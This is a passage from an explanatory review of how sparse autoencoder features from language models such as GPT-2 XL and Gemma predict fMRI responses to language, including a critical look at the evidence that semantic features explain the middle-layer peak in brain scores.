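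Guo, Wu and Yiu trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens. Each SAE for GPT-2 XL had 16,384 features, about ten times the layer's 1,600 dimensions, and each one for Llama-3.1-8B had 32,768, eight times the layer's 4,096. About 50 features were active on an average token. A larger $\alpha$ would reduce that number but make the reconstruction worse. A larger dictionary can improve the reconstruction without more active features, but it can also split one feature into several narrower ones. At the extreme, a dictionary with an entry for every possible vector would reconstruct each token perfectly from one feature without explaining anything about it.

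The reconstructions captured at least 95% of the variance in every layer, but they could still have lost almost all of a low-variance direction that helps predict a voxel's response. Guo, Wu and Yiu therefore fitted an encoding model to the reconstruction error, the part of each vector that the SAE missed. Its brain score was 0.031, about a tenth of the best layer's score, so the SAEs seem to have lost little information that a weighted sum could use to predict brain responses.

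An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the features the language model uses. The mathematical argument that it can find them comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few active parts from a small number of measurements. *From superposition to sparse codes* applies this theory to neural networks and concludes that sparse coding can recover the original features, though in an arbitrary order. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proves that SAEs with a threshold can identify the units that the paper defines as a language model's "atoms".

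Such results depend on assumptions about the layer. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces SAE research to the theory of superposition and the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent many of the variables they compute with as directions. If the layer represents some information another way, an SAE can still produce a sparse description, but its entries need not correspond to anything the model uses. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers usually judge an SAE by whether people can interpret its features.

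### JumpReLU, TopK and Matryoshka

The L1 penalty shrinks every activation, including those of features that are clearly present. In the example, the time component of "yesterday" was 2, but the SAE recorded 1.5. JumpReLU avoids this by giving each feature a threshold. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it keep their full value. With a threshold of 0.6 and no negative constant, the SAE would record 2 for time and 0 for the other features, which halves the squared error to 0.25. JumpReLU's training penalty depends on the number of active features, not the sum of their activations, so shrinking the activation of a feature that stays active doesn't reduce the penalty.

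A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. However, it uses as many features for a comma as for a word rich in meaning. BatchTopK lets the number vary by keeping the largest activations across a batch of tokens, with an average of $k$ per token. A token's features then depend on which other tokens are in its batch. *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, the documentation for an SAE with 4,096 features and $k = 32$, reports that the released file includes a fixed threshold for this reason. Without the threshold, the SAE would produce different activations on new data from those in training.

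Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put the features in order. Training requires the first group of features to reconstruct the vector as well as it can alone, then the first two groups together, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2 + \text{a sparsity penalty, if the design uses one.}$$

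*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used an existing Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, and the SAE has about 32,000 features. The SAE reconstructs the layer from its first $m$ features, with $m$ equal to 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and the full dictionary. The first 128 features contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last group contributes only to the full one.

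A made-up example shows why this order runs from general to fine-grained features. Suppose the vector for "poodle" is (3, 1), where the first coordinate is shared by all animals and the second is specific to poodles. An ordinary SAE could reconstruct it from an "animal" feature at 3 and a "poodle" feature at 1, or from a single "poodle" feature that points toward (3, 1), at 3.16. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single feature has a lower L1 penalty. The "animal" feature may then fail to activate on poodles, a fault called absorption.

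In a Matryoshka SAE, the first group has too few features to give every dog breed its own, so "poodle" has to go in a later group. If only "poodle" were active, the first group would reconstruct nothing and its squared error would be 10. With "animal" active in the first group, that error is 1. Training therefore favours an "animal" feature that stays active on poodles and a later feature that adds the detail.

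Lepori and colleagues counted how many features in each group were active on at least one of the 200 varied sentences in their main experiment:

| Group | Features | Active on at least one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most general) | 128 | 122 (95%) |
| 2 | 384 | 342 (89%) |
| 3 | 1,536 | 1,186 (77%) |
| 4 | 6,144 | 3,397 (55%) |
| 5 (most fine-grained) | 24,576 | 5,921 (24%) |

"General" here means useful for reconstructing many of the language model's vectors, whatever kind of content the feature represents. The first group includes features that Lepori and colleagues labelled as people, scenery and emotions, but also one for possessive pronouns and two that respond to the first token of a text. The second group includes a feature for questions, and the third includes one for statements about consequences. Comparing general with fine-grained features is therefore different from comparing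 semantic features with other kinds.

### Labelling the features

An SAE returns numbered features without names. To label one, researchers run a lot of text through the language model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists such passages for many SAEs. The passages for one feature in the Gemma SAE included "a slow-moving train-wreck that would do economic damage" and "it will always crash halfway through". Lepori and colleagues labelled this feature "Failure".

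People cannot read examples for tens of thousands of features per layer, so Guo, Wu and Yiu had GPT-4 sort the features into five categories (semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other). In layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, one semantic feature responded to "terrified of the dark" and one syntactic feature to "the man who came". A feature belonged to the prediction category if its activity correlated above 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about the next token, as estimated from that feature's layer.

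Two graduate students checked 500 features in each layer, 100 from each category. Agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest for the "other" category, at 0.58. The students moved 11% of GPT-4's semantic features to another category, so a set of "semantic features" labeled this way probably includes some that respond mainly to grammar or word form. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that using one language model to label another may introduce shared biases. Their main results held when they gave each feature a probability for each category instead of a single label.

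These labels are also based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly, but most of the feature's activity may be weaker and occur in other contexts. A regression uses all of that activity, so its prediction for a voxel could depend on activity that the label does not describe.

### Matching features to scans and sentences

The SAE gives each token its own activations, while a scan covers several tokens. For stories, Guo, Wu and Yiu combined the activations with a standard curve for the blood response and averaged them within each two-second scan. Lepori and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens for their main dataset, in which each voxel had one response per sentence. For stories, they averaged tokens within words and then words within two-second intervals.

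Encoding each word before averaging preserves information that averaging first would lose, because the encoder is nonlinear. In the two-dimensional example, suppose one scan contains the time word and the number word. Encoding each word, with no constants, and then averaging gives 0.5 for time and 0.5 for number. Averaging the layer vectors first gives (0.2, −0.4), because the two directions partly cancel, and the encoder would then find only 0.2 of each.

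Averaging also makes the features less sparse. If a scan covers seven tokens with 50 active features each, up to 350 features can be active in the average. Averaging can also change what a feature measures. Lepori and colleagues found that two of the features their encoding models often selected were active on the first token of a sentence. If such a feature has an activation of 12 on that token and none elsewhere, it averages 1.5 over a sentence of eight tokens and 1.0 over one of twelve. The sentences all had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contained more words that the language model splits into pieces, and these are mostly rare words. Averaging therefore turned a first-token feature into an indirect measure of word frequency, which could not have been discovered from the feature's most active passages alone.

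### Sparse concepts in story-listening data

Before researchers applied SAEs to language-model layers for this purpose, they commonly modeled meaning in the brain with word embeddings. In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) recorded the brain activity of seven people as they listened to more than two hours of stories. They represented each word with 985 numbers that reflect how often it occurs near common words. Words such as "month" and "week" have similar vectors because they appear near similar words. These vectors are dense (most of their entries are active for most words), so they have the problem that Zeng and Gallant identified.

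Zeng and Gallant's Sparse Concept Encoding Model converts dense word embeddings into a larger set of "concept atoms", learned by a method closely related to an SAE. Their published dictionary has 1,000 atoms. Each word activates only a few atoms, and no activation is negative, which makes a voxel's weights easier to interpret. The sign of a weight shows whether the concept goes with a stronger or weaker response. A dense coordinate can be positive or negative, so a positive weight on it could reflect a stronger response to words at one end or a weaker response to words at the other.

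The sparse model predicted fMRI responses to stories as well as conventional dense models did. Zeng and Gallant used its weights to separate the overlapping cortical representations of time, space and number. They also compared the maps for different concepts and found structure in the similarities between them. A dense model's weights would not have allowed a separate map for each concept.

The sparse features did not predict better. They would have in the two-dimensional example, because no weighted sum of the two coordinates can match either voxel. Results for SAEs are similar. All the features of a GPT-2 XL layer together scored slightly lower than the model's best layers, and Lepori and colleagues' Matryoshka features roughly matched the dense layer. Perhaps feature directions in real layers overlap too little to harm prediction, or voxels combine so many features that a dense description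 predicts them just as well. In either case, the argument for sparse features is that they are easier to interpret.

Zeng and Gallant used embeddings of single words, which cannot represent much of what context contributes. Lepori and colleagues compared the 1,000 atoms with features from Gemma's layer 12, using their own recordings of people listening to sentences. The Gemma features predicted responses in the language network better. They came from a contextual model and a dictionary about 30 times as large, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of context and dictionary size.

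A sparse dictionary removes the ambiguity caused by superposition, but its features can still be correlated in the stories people hear. If a story mentions numbers mostly in phrases such as "three days", the time and number features rise and fall together, and regression can't be used reliably to determine which one a voxel responds to. Guo, Wu and Yiu also had more features than scans: 16,384 features, but only about six hours of recordings per person, or roughly 10,800 scans. Many sets of weights then fit the training data equally well, and the choice among them depends on the regression penalty. Ridge regression spreads the weight over features that occur together. Lepori and colleagues first used lasso regression, which sets most weights to exactly zero and tends to keep one feature from a correlated group, even if another would predict almost as well. The weight on a single SAE feature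 is therefore weaker evidence about a voxel than the joint score of a whole category.

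## The case that semantic features explain the peak

In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested which content matters by changing the text. They used recordings of ten people who had read 627 sentences in a scanner, in passages of three or four sentences. They fitted encoding models to GPT-2 XL's vectors for the original sentences, then gave GPT-2 XL altered versions of the held-out sentences and measured how well the new vectors predicted the responses to the originals.

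| Text given to GPT-2 XL | Brain score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 | |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 | 8% |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 | 24% |
| Content words only | 0.28 | 20% |
| Nouns only | 0.21 | 42% |
| Function words only | 0.06 | 83% |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |

Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Function words, such as "in", "every" and "to", did no better on their own than a random list of words. A reversed sentence has almost no usable grammar, yet it scored three-quarters as high as the original. The pattern held when Kauf and colleagues also fitted the encoding models to altered text, so unfamiliar input to the regression doesn't fully explain the drops.

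Sentences from one passage could fall into both the training and the test data, which probably favours content words because they indicate which passage a sentence comes from. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that similarity between neighbouring measurements heavily affects random splits of these recordings, and that features that ignore context explain most of GPT-2 XL's score on them. This agrees with Kauf and colleagues that word meaning is important, but it makes the middle-layer peak more puzzling. If the score depended only on which words occur, the early layers should do well because they stay closest to the words. Kauf and colleagues reported the best layer for each condition and did not try to explain why some layers do better than others.

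### Feature types across the layers

Guo, Wu and Yiu did try, with the SAEs described above. Their main recordings come from eight people who each listened to 27 stories. These recordings include no task for locating each person's language network, so they took about 5,000 voxels per person from a standard anatomical map of it. At each layer they fitted separate encoding models to all the SAE features, to each category of feature, and to a random subset with as many features as the semantic category. For GPT-2 XL, the average brain scores were:

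| Layer | All features | Semantic | Syntactic | Prediction | Lexical | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.091 |
| 12 | 0.258 | 0.189 | 0.121 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.138 |
| 20 | 0.297 | 0.271 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0.187 |
| 24 | 0.304 | 0.285 | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.019 | 0.198 |
| 36 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.109 | 0.114 | 0.011 | 0.154 |
| 44 | 0.198 | 0.132 | 0.078 | 0.098 | 0.008 | 0.107 |

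At layer 24, semantic features alone reach 94% of the correlation for all features, or 88% of the variance that all features explain. Their share of the correlation ranges only from 93% to 96% across listeners. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, it is 95% (0.319 for semantic features and 0.335 for all features). At layer 4 of GPT-2 XL, semantic features reach only half the correlation for all features and do slightly worse than lexical or syntactic features.

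The mix of features in the dictionary also changes with depth. Lexical features, which respond to word forms such as the ending "-ment", fall from 55% of the dictionary at the first layer to 5% at layer 44, while prediction features rise from 5% to 37%. Semantic features are most common at layer 24, where they make up 41%. Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that the middle layers predict brain responses best because they contain the most information about meaning, before later layers specialise in choosing the next token. This explanation is similar to the feature-discovery and two-phase accounts, but those don't specify what kind of information makes the middle layers predictive.

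The result does not depend much on individual labels. When Guo, Wu and Yiu reassigned the 11% of semantic features that they counted as mislabelled, the semantic score fell from 0.285 to 0.274. Their breakdown of the human checks suggests a higher error rate, since the students agreed with only 82% of GPT-4's semantic labels. Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company, relabelled 200 features, and its agreement with GPT-4 on the semantic ones was 0.87 on the scale used for the human checks. Changing a random fifth of the labels reduced the variance that only semantic features explain from 0.048 to 0.035, which was still well above the figure for any other category.

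### How much the other features can replace

When Guo, Wu and Yiu fitted an encoding model to all the non-semantic features of layer 24 together, it scored 0.189, or 62% of the full score. This share and the 94% for semantic features add up to far more than 100% because much of what the two groups predict is the same.

Squaring the scores gives an approximate partition of the explained variance. All features together explain 0.092 of the variance, semantic features alone 0.081, and non-semantic features alone 0.036. Semantic features therefore uniquely explain about 0.057 (about 60% of the explained variance), non-semantic features uniquely explain 0.011 (12%), and the remaining 0.025 is shared.

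Guo, Wu and Yiu's own partition separates all five categories:

| Category at layer 24 | Explained alone | Explained uniquely | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.081 | 0.048 | 52% |
| Syntactic | 0.016 | 0.011 | 12% |
| Prediction | 0.008 | 0.006 | 7% |
| Lexical | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Other | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Shared | | 0.026 | 28% |

The unique semantic part should equal the 0.057 above, since both measure what the full model loses without semantic features. The gap does not affect the ranking, but it means the exact percentages deserve little weight. In either version, semantic features have by far the largest unique contribution, and about a quarter of the explained variance cannot be assigned to a single category.

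They also calculated Shapley values, which average the gain from adding a category over all possible orders of adding the five. The semantic value was 0.054, which they give as 65% of the total. By construction, Shapley values should add up to the variance that the full model explains, but these add up to 0.083 instead of 0.092. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that the number of features in each category doesn't affect the method, which does treat each category as a single unit. But a category with 6,700 features can add more to a prediction than one with 1,800 simply because it is larger, and its Shapley value will include that advantage.

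The ablation results are harder to interpret. Guo, Wu and Yiu replaced the activity of one group of features with its average and measured how much the prediction of brain responses got worse. They report these losses in r²:

| Features removed at layer 24 | Loss in r² |
|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.14 |
| Random, with the same total variance | 0.06 |
| Random, same number | 0.05 |
| Syntactic | 0.02 |
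| Prediction | 0.01 |

The semantic loss of 0.14 is larger than the 0.092 that the full model explains, and a squared correlation cannot fall below zero. The results for Llama-3.1-8B have the same problem. Its scores correspond to r² values of 0.112 for English, 0.089 for Chinese and 0.097 for French, but the reported losses are 0.14, 0.11 and 0.12.

One possible reason is that the ablation uses a different measure of explained variance, which becomes negative when predictions are worse than the average response. Another is that averaging r² over voxels gives a larger number than squaring the average r. The losses may also actually be in r, in which case the score would fall from 0.304 to a plausible 0.164. Whatever the reason, the 0.14 cannot be compared with the other figures.

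Guo, Wu and Yiu avoided this problem in a second test by fitting a new encoding model after removing the semantic features. Its score was 0.194, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.055 in r². Refitting is also fairer, because a regression fitted to complete activity can fail on altered activity for reasons unrelated to missing information. The paper describes the ablations as consistent with a causal role for semantic features. But the ablations change only the input to a regression, so any causal role is in the regression's predictions, and the test does not show what causes the brain's responses.

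### What 94% is worth

Features in a layer overlap so much that almost any large group predicts fairly well. The semantic score therefore needs to be compared with what other predictors achieve at layer 24:

| Predictors | Brain score | Share of full r | Share of full r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.304 | 100% | 100% |
| Semantic features | 0.285 | 94% | 88% |
| Answers to about 100 yes/no questions | 0.278 | 91% | 84% |
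| Main directions of variance (PCA) | 0.251 | 83% | 68% |
| Random features, matched for dimensionality | 0.218 | 72% | 51% |
| Random features, matched for variance | 0.213 | 70% | 49% |
| Random features, matched for number | 0.198 | 65% | 42% |
| Ratings of single words | 0.194 | 64% | 41% |
| All non-semantic features | 0.189 | 62% | 39% |

Semantic features alone reach 94% of the full score, but a random subset of the same size reaches 65%. The evidence for semantic content is therefore the difference between their scores, 0.087, rather than the 94% itself. Semantic features make up 41% of the dictionary but have 52% of its total activation variance, so a random subset needs about 55% of the dictionary to match their variance. Matching for variance reduces the difference to 0.072.

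If the random features came from the whole dictionary, about 41% of them were semantic, which makes these baselines stricter than they look. It would also explain why a random 41% of the dictionary predicts slightly better than the entire non-semantic 59%. Because the random set is smaller, its advantage is good evidence that semantic features are more useful than others at this layer.

Dimensionality, the main rival explanation from work on whole layers, does not account for the difference either. Measured by the participation ratio, layer 24 has an effective dimensionality of 847, compared with 312 at layer 4 and 198 at layer 44. A random projection to 847 dimensions scored 0.201. The semantic features have a higher effective dimensionality, about 1,200, so this projection is not a perfect match, but the random subset matched for dimensionality did only a little better. Effective dimensionality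 is also more than 50% higher at layer 4 than at layer 44, even though the two layers have almost identical brain scores.

The comparison with yes/no questions supports the idea that meaning matters but weakens the case for SAEs. In that method, a language model answers about 100 questions about the text, and the answers become the predictors. Its score did not differ significantly from that of some 6,700 semantic features. The single-word ratings covered only concreteness, pleasantness, emotional intensity and social content, so their lower score could reflect the small number of ratings as much as the lack of context.

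### Whether the size of the category produces the curve

These comparisons all concern one layer, but the middle-layer peak is a difference between layers. The number of semantic features also changes with depth, from about 2,000 at layer 4 to 6,700 at layer 24 and 3,600 at layer 44. An encoding model with three times as many predictors from a redundant layer will often do better, whatever the predictors represent.

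The random subsets show how much this matters, because they have the same number of features as the semantic category at each layer:

| Layer | Semantic features | Random subset's share of the full score | Semantic lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,970 (12%) | 47% | 0.007 |
| 12 | 4,420 (27%) | 53% | 0.051 |
| 20 | 6,390 (39%) | 63% | 0.084 |
| 24 | 6,720 (41%) | 65% | 0.087 |
| 36 | 4,420 (27%) | 59% | 0.044 |
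| 44 | 3,600 (22%) | 54% | 0.025 |

From layer 4 to layer 24, the semantic score rises by 0.187 and the random score by 0.107. From layer 24 to layer 44, they fall by 0.153 and 0.091. Randomly chosen features therefore reproduce more than half of the semantic score's rise and fall. Some of this must come from subset size, since the subsets recover a larger share of the full score at layers where they are larger. Some of it reflects changes in the layer as a whole. The random subsets also contain more semantic features in the middle of the network, roughly 2,750 at layer 24 compared with 240 at layer 4.

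Subtracting the score of an equal number of random features from the semantic score removes the general benefit of having more predictors. The remaining difference also peaks at layer 24, where it is twelve times as large as at layer 4 and more than three times as large as at layer 44. This is the strongest direct support for the semantic explanation in the layer table. The middle layers have more semantic features, and those features as a group also beat random ones by a wider margin.

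However, the lead follows the number of semantic features almost exactly. When the lead is plotted against that number, using the table above, a straight line through layers 4 and 24 predicts the lead at each of the other four layers to within 0.01. Layers 12 and 36, on opposite sides of the peak, have the same number of semantic features and similar leads (0.051 and 0.044). If each semantic feature were slightly more useful than an average feature, and equally so at every depth, the middle layers could have a larger lead just because they have more semantic features.

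That may still be a kind of semantic explanation. A layer that represents more distinctions of meaning should need more features, so matching the number of features could remove part of the effect that Guo, Wu and Yiu want to explain. But the number of features is a poor measure of how many distinctions a layer represents, because it also depends on how finely the SAE splits each concept and where GPT-4 sets the boundaries between categories.

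Testing the same number of features at every layer would separate the effect of what the features represent from the effect of how many there are. Researchers could repeatedly draw, say, 1,900 semantic features from each layer and compare them with 1,900 non-semantic features from the same layer, matched for activation variance, effective dimensionality and how often they are active in the stories. If the semantic features' advantage still peaked in the middle layers, the semantic features there would be more useful for predicting brain responses. If the advantage were the same at all depths, the middle layers would differ only in how many semantic features they have. A stricter test would track individual features across layers. This is feasible at least between nearby layers, since Guo, Wu and Yiu matched 72% of layer 24's features to a similar one at layer 20.

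Another test is to remove the semantic features at every layer and see whether the peak disappears. Guo, Wu and Yiu give the score for non-semantic features alone only at layer 24, where it is 0.189, but their other results limit what it could be at layers 4 and 44. If the semantic and non-semantic groups together explain no more variance than the sum of what each explains alone, and neither does better than all features combined, the non-semantic score must be between 0.169 and 0.195 at layer 4 and between 0.148 and 0.198 at layer 44. The curve without semantic features would therefore be nearly flat, whereas with all features it rises from 0.195 at layer 4 to 0.304 at layer 24, then falls to 0.198 at layer 44.

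This is better evidence about the peak than the 94%, though it has the same weakness. Removing the semantic category removes 41% of the features at layer 24 but only 12% at layer 4. Removing as many random features as semantic ones at each layer, then refitting the encoding model, would show how much of the flattening comes from removing more features at layer 24.

Syntactic features fall from 26% of the dictionary at layer 12 to 22% at layer 24, but their score rises slightly, from 0.121 to 0.127. A larger share of syntactic features therefore can't explain the rise. The middle layers' advantage extends to some grammatical features, but only weakly.

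### Grammar inside semantic features

Work on an older model suggests that grammar causes the peak. In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) used the 12-layer model BERT and brain recordings of 18 people listening to one story. For each of six sentence properties, they used linear regression to predict BERT's vectors from the property's label, then subtracted the prediction from the vectors. Small classifiers had recovered the properties from the original vectors with about 70% to 97% accuracy, but did little better than guessing after the subtraction.

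Removing any of the six properties lowered the brain scores. Removing "top constituents", the sequence of main phrases in a sentence (such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase), changed the shape of the curve most, eliminating the middle-layer peak in all the language regions. Removing the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree had a similar effect in temporal and frontal areas. The results for GPT-2 were similar.

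The findings of Oota and colleagues contradict those of Guo, Wu and Yiu less than they seem to. The three properties that Oota and colleagues call semantic are the tense of the main verb and whether the subject and the object are singular or plural. None of these concerns what a sentence is about, so the study does not compare grammar with the kind of meaning that the SAE categories describe. All the words in a sentence also had the same phrase-structure label, so subtracting whatever BERT's vectors shared with that label could have removed other information that distinguishes sentences.

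The SAE categories also don't separate meaning from grammar cleanly. One of Guo, Wu and Yiu's clearest semantic features at layer 24 represents mental states. The passages that activate it most strongly include "she believed that he", "they wanted to help" and "she decided to tell". These verbs describe thoughts and intentions, but they also introduce a clause inside another clause. In Baroni and colleagues' comparison, that structure raised dimensionality around the layers where it generally peaks. If the brain responds to the nesting, an encoding model will attribute the response to a semantic feature. A grammatical property could also be spread over many features with semantic labels, and removing those features would remove the property too.

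Other evidence suggests that grammatical knowledge contributes to brain scores. As language models get larger and better, a difference develops in how well they predict the left and right hemispheres. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed models during training and found that this difference emerges together with knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns. The difference matched performance on tests of using language in the world less closely, and the same held in two further languages. These results concern hemispheres, not layers, so they are compatible with a semantic explanation of the middle-layer peak.

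The best independent support for the semantic explanation comes from *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), which fixes the number of features in advance. Four language models rated the content words of a story on 65 properties, such as colour, movement and pleasantness, once with each word alone and once with the ten preceding tokens. A knife, for example, is less pleasant when someone has cut himself with it than when someone is chopping vegetables. In a separate study, 921 people rated words in different contexts. The correlation between their ratings and the models' average ratings was 75% to 81% of the maximum that the variation between people allowed.

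Kolling and colleagues used the ratings to predict the brain responses of seven people from the same collection of story recordings that Guo, Wu and Yiu used. Ratings of words in context predicted responses in language areas better than ratings of isolated words did. Both sets of ratings covered the same 65 properties, so the number of properties cannot explain the improvement. The improvement is also consistent with the low scores of the early layers, which have combined little context. The ratings in context still explained some unique variance after Kolling and colleagues accounted for parts of speech, the distance between grammatically linked words and the depth of the sentence tree. They call these grammatical controls minimal.

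Llama-2-7B's contextual vectors predicted brain responses better than the ratings did. The vectors contain meanings that the 65 rated properties don't cover, as well as grammar and other information, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these improved the prediction. In the inferior and middle frontal areas, the vectors also shared more variance with the grammatical controls than the ratings did.

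### Reading times and other languages

Guo, Wu and Yiu also tested whether semantic features predict how long people take to read each word, using two public datasets. In one, 181 people read ten stories one word at a time. In the other, an eye tracker recorded 84 people reading 55 short passages. The baseline model included each word's length, frequency, position and surprisal, and the previous word's length and frequency. They added the best layer's semantic features to this baseline, compressed to 50 numbers per word.

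The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a statistical model fits, rose by 38.4 for the stories. For the passages, it rose by 24.7 for the first reading of a word and 31.2 for total reading time. Guo, Wu and Yiu report p < 0.001 for all three. However, adding 50 numbers unrelated to reading would raise the log-likelihood by about 25 on average, by chance alone. If each of the 50 numbers had its own coefficient, a standard test would give p-values of about 0.009 for the stories, 0.5 for first readings and 0.11 for total reading time.

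The control used the same number of non-semantic features and gained only 2.1. Chance alone would produce a much larger gain with 50 coefficients, so the test may have worked differently. Until it is clear how the test worked, the reading-time results add little to the case. Even if they hold up, they would show that the features matter for reading, but wouldn't explain why the middle layers predict brain responses best.

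In an exploratory analysis, Guo, Wu and Yiu looked for brain responses to unexpected meaning. For each semantic feature at layer 24, they took the part of its activity that they could not predict from the most similar feature at layer 20. Adding these "semantic prediction errors" to the semantic features raised the brain score from 0.285 to 0.303, with improvements for seven of the eight listeners. They regard this as preliminary evidence for predictive processing. However, a listener's prediction error would be the difference between a word and what the listener expected before hearing it. The two layers process the same word, so the difference between them reflects what four layers of computation add.

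A check in other languages used Llama-3.1-8B and brain recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*. Semantic features scored 0.276 for 15 Chinese listeners, compared with a full score of 0.298, and 0.291 for 12 French listeners, compared with 0.312. Both are 93% of the full score, close to the English result. Random subsets scored 0.185 for the Chinese listeners and 0.201 for the French listeners.

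The high scores are surprising because the Chinese data covered two chapters of the book and the French data only one. The published *Little Prince* recordings have nine runs of about 11 minutes per language. Even if a chapter was a whole run, the French encoding models would have had about 330 scans per person to fit a dictionary of 32,768 features, compared with about 10,800 scans for English. Yet the French score was only slightly below the English score of 0.335.

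The same three researchers obtained much lower figures from the full set of these recordings in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026). They estimated noise ceilings of 0.234 for 35 Chinese listeners and 0.243 for 28 French listeners, and the best language model scored 0.198 in Chinese and 0.197 in French. The semantic features therefore scored above the estimated ceilings. The results are compatible because the listeners and voxels were not all the same, and ceilings based on comparisons between people tend to be too low. But the discrepancy is a reason to treat the Chinese and French results as weak confirmation.

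Guo, Wu and Yiu's paper went through review for CoNLL 2026, a conference on computational language learning. The paper links to a code repository, and the researchers promise to release the SAE weights and feature labels. Others could then run the comparison with equal numbers of features without scanning anyone. The closest independent studies are not replications. *Back to the Feature* applied SAE features to ECoG recordings of people listening to a story. Lepori and colleagues analysed fMRI recordings of eight people listening to sentences, and included surprisal as a separate predictor from the SAE features to test how much it explains without them.

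## The case that a few general features and surprisal are enough

Lepori and colleagues also used SAE features to predict brain responses, but sorted them by how general they are instead of by the kind of content they represent. They found that surprisal and a small set of features, drawn disproportionately from the most general ones, predict responses to sentences about as well as the full layer does. In part of the frontal lobe, surprisal alone does nearly as well. This suggests much of the fine detail in a middle layer, including thousands of narrow semantic features, contributes little to its brain score.

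### Two dimensions shared across people

The recordings come from *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of patterns shared across people's responses. Eight people listened to 200 unrelated six-word sentences, such as "They finished eating their chicken dumplings", and heard each one three times. They were in a 7-tesla scanner, which is more sensitive than the common 3-tesla kind and allowed 1.8-millimetre voxels. The order was random, so neighbouring sentences did not share a topic. This avoids a problem with Kauf and colleagues' recordings, where sentences from one passage could fall into both the training and the test data.

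Tuckute and colleagues kept the voxels in which the signal was more than 0.4 times as large as the noise, measured in standard deviations. For the average of three hearings, this corresponds to a noise ceiling of at least 0.57 as a correlation. They put the remaining 19,485 voxels from all eight people into one table, with a row for each sentence. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns across sentences that account for as much of the repeatable variance as possible. With two patterns, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the predicted response of voxel $v$ to sentence $s$ is

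$$\hat{y}_v(s) = a_v\,p_1(s) + b_v\,p_2(s) + c_v ,$$

where the weights $a_v$ and $b_v$ describe the voxel's tuning and $c_v$ is a constant.

To find out how many patterns people share, the researchers extracted patterns from seven people's responses and used them to predict the eighth person's. The predictions were best with two patterns, which explained 11.9% of the variance, or 29% of the 41.2% that a perfect model could explain. The component analysis gave a similar estimate, 34%.

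The first pattern follows processing difficulty. It correlated most strongly (−0.70) with people's ratings of how often they would come across such a sentence. It also correlated at 0.57 with reading times from a task in which people chose, at each word, between the real next word and one that did not fit. The second pattern runs from concrete to abstract meaning and correlated at −0.52 with ratings of concreteness. Most voxels in the language network responded more strongly to difficult and abstract sentences, and only 8% did so for easy or concrete ones.

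Two numbers are not enough to represent what a sentence means. Tuckute and colleagues point out that "My skin feels like melting wax" and "Water drips from the exhaust pipe" have similar positions in this two-dimensional space. The two dimensions also leave about two-thirds of the explainable variance unaccounted for. Tuckute and colleagues attribute the rest to differences between people, but acknowledge that a larger and more varied set of sentences might reveal more dimensions that people share.

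### Surprisal plus a small set of features

Lepori and colleagues used the same recordings to test whether features of a language model could reproduce these two dimensions and show what content underlies them. They ran each sentence through Gemma-2-2b and averaged the activity at layer 12 over the sentence's tokens. They then compared regressions on three descriptions of that layer: the 2,304 values of the residual stream, the features of a JumpReLU SAE, and the features of a Matryoshka SAE. Every regression also included the sentence's average surprisal, and the baseline used surprisal alone.

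For each voxel, they kept the 8,000 SAE features that correlated most strongly with its response. This is a mild filter for the Matryoshka SAE, because only 10,968 of its features were active on any of the sentences. Lasso regression then reduced the set much further. It minimises

$$\lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1 ,$$

which differs from ridge regression in that the penalty depends on the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares. If the features are uncorrelated, lasso moves every least-squares weight towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. With an amount of 0.5, for example, weights of 3, 1 and 0.4 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the third feature drops out. A ridge regression then combined the surviving features with surprisal. Lepori and colleagues selected and fitted the features on 160 sentences, predicted the other 40, and repeated this until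 they had tested every sentence. They scored each voxel by its correlation relative to the noise ceiling.

Every model includes surprisal, so the comparison measures only what the features add to it. The comparison attributes to surprisal any predictive power that the two share. If the features add nothing in some brain area, surprisal is sufficient there, but the features alone might predict responses equally well.

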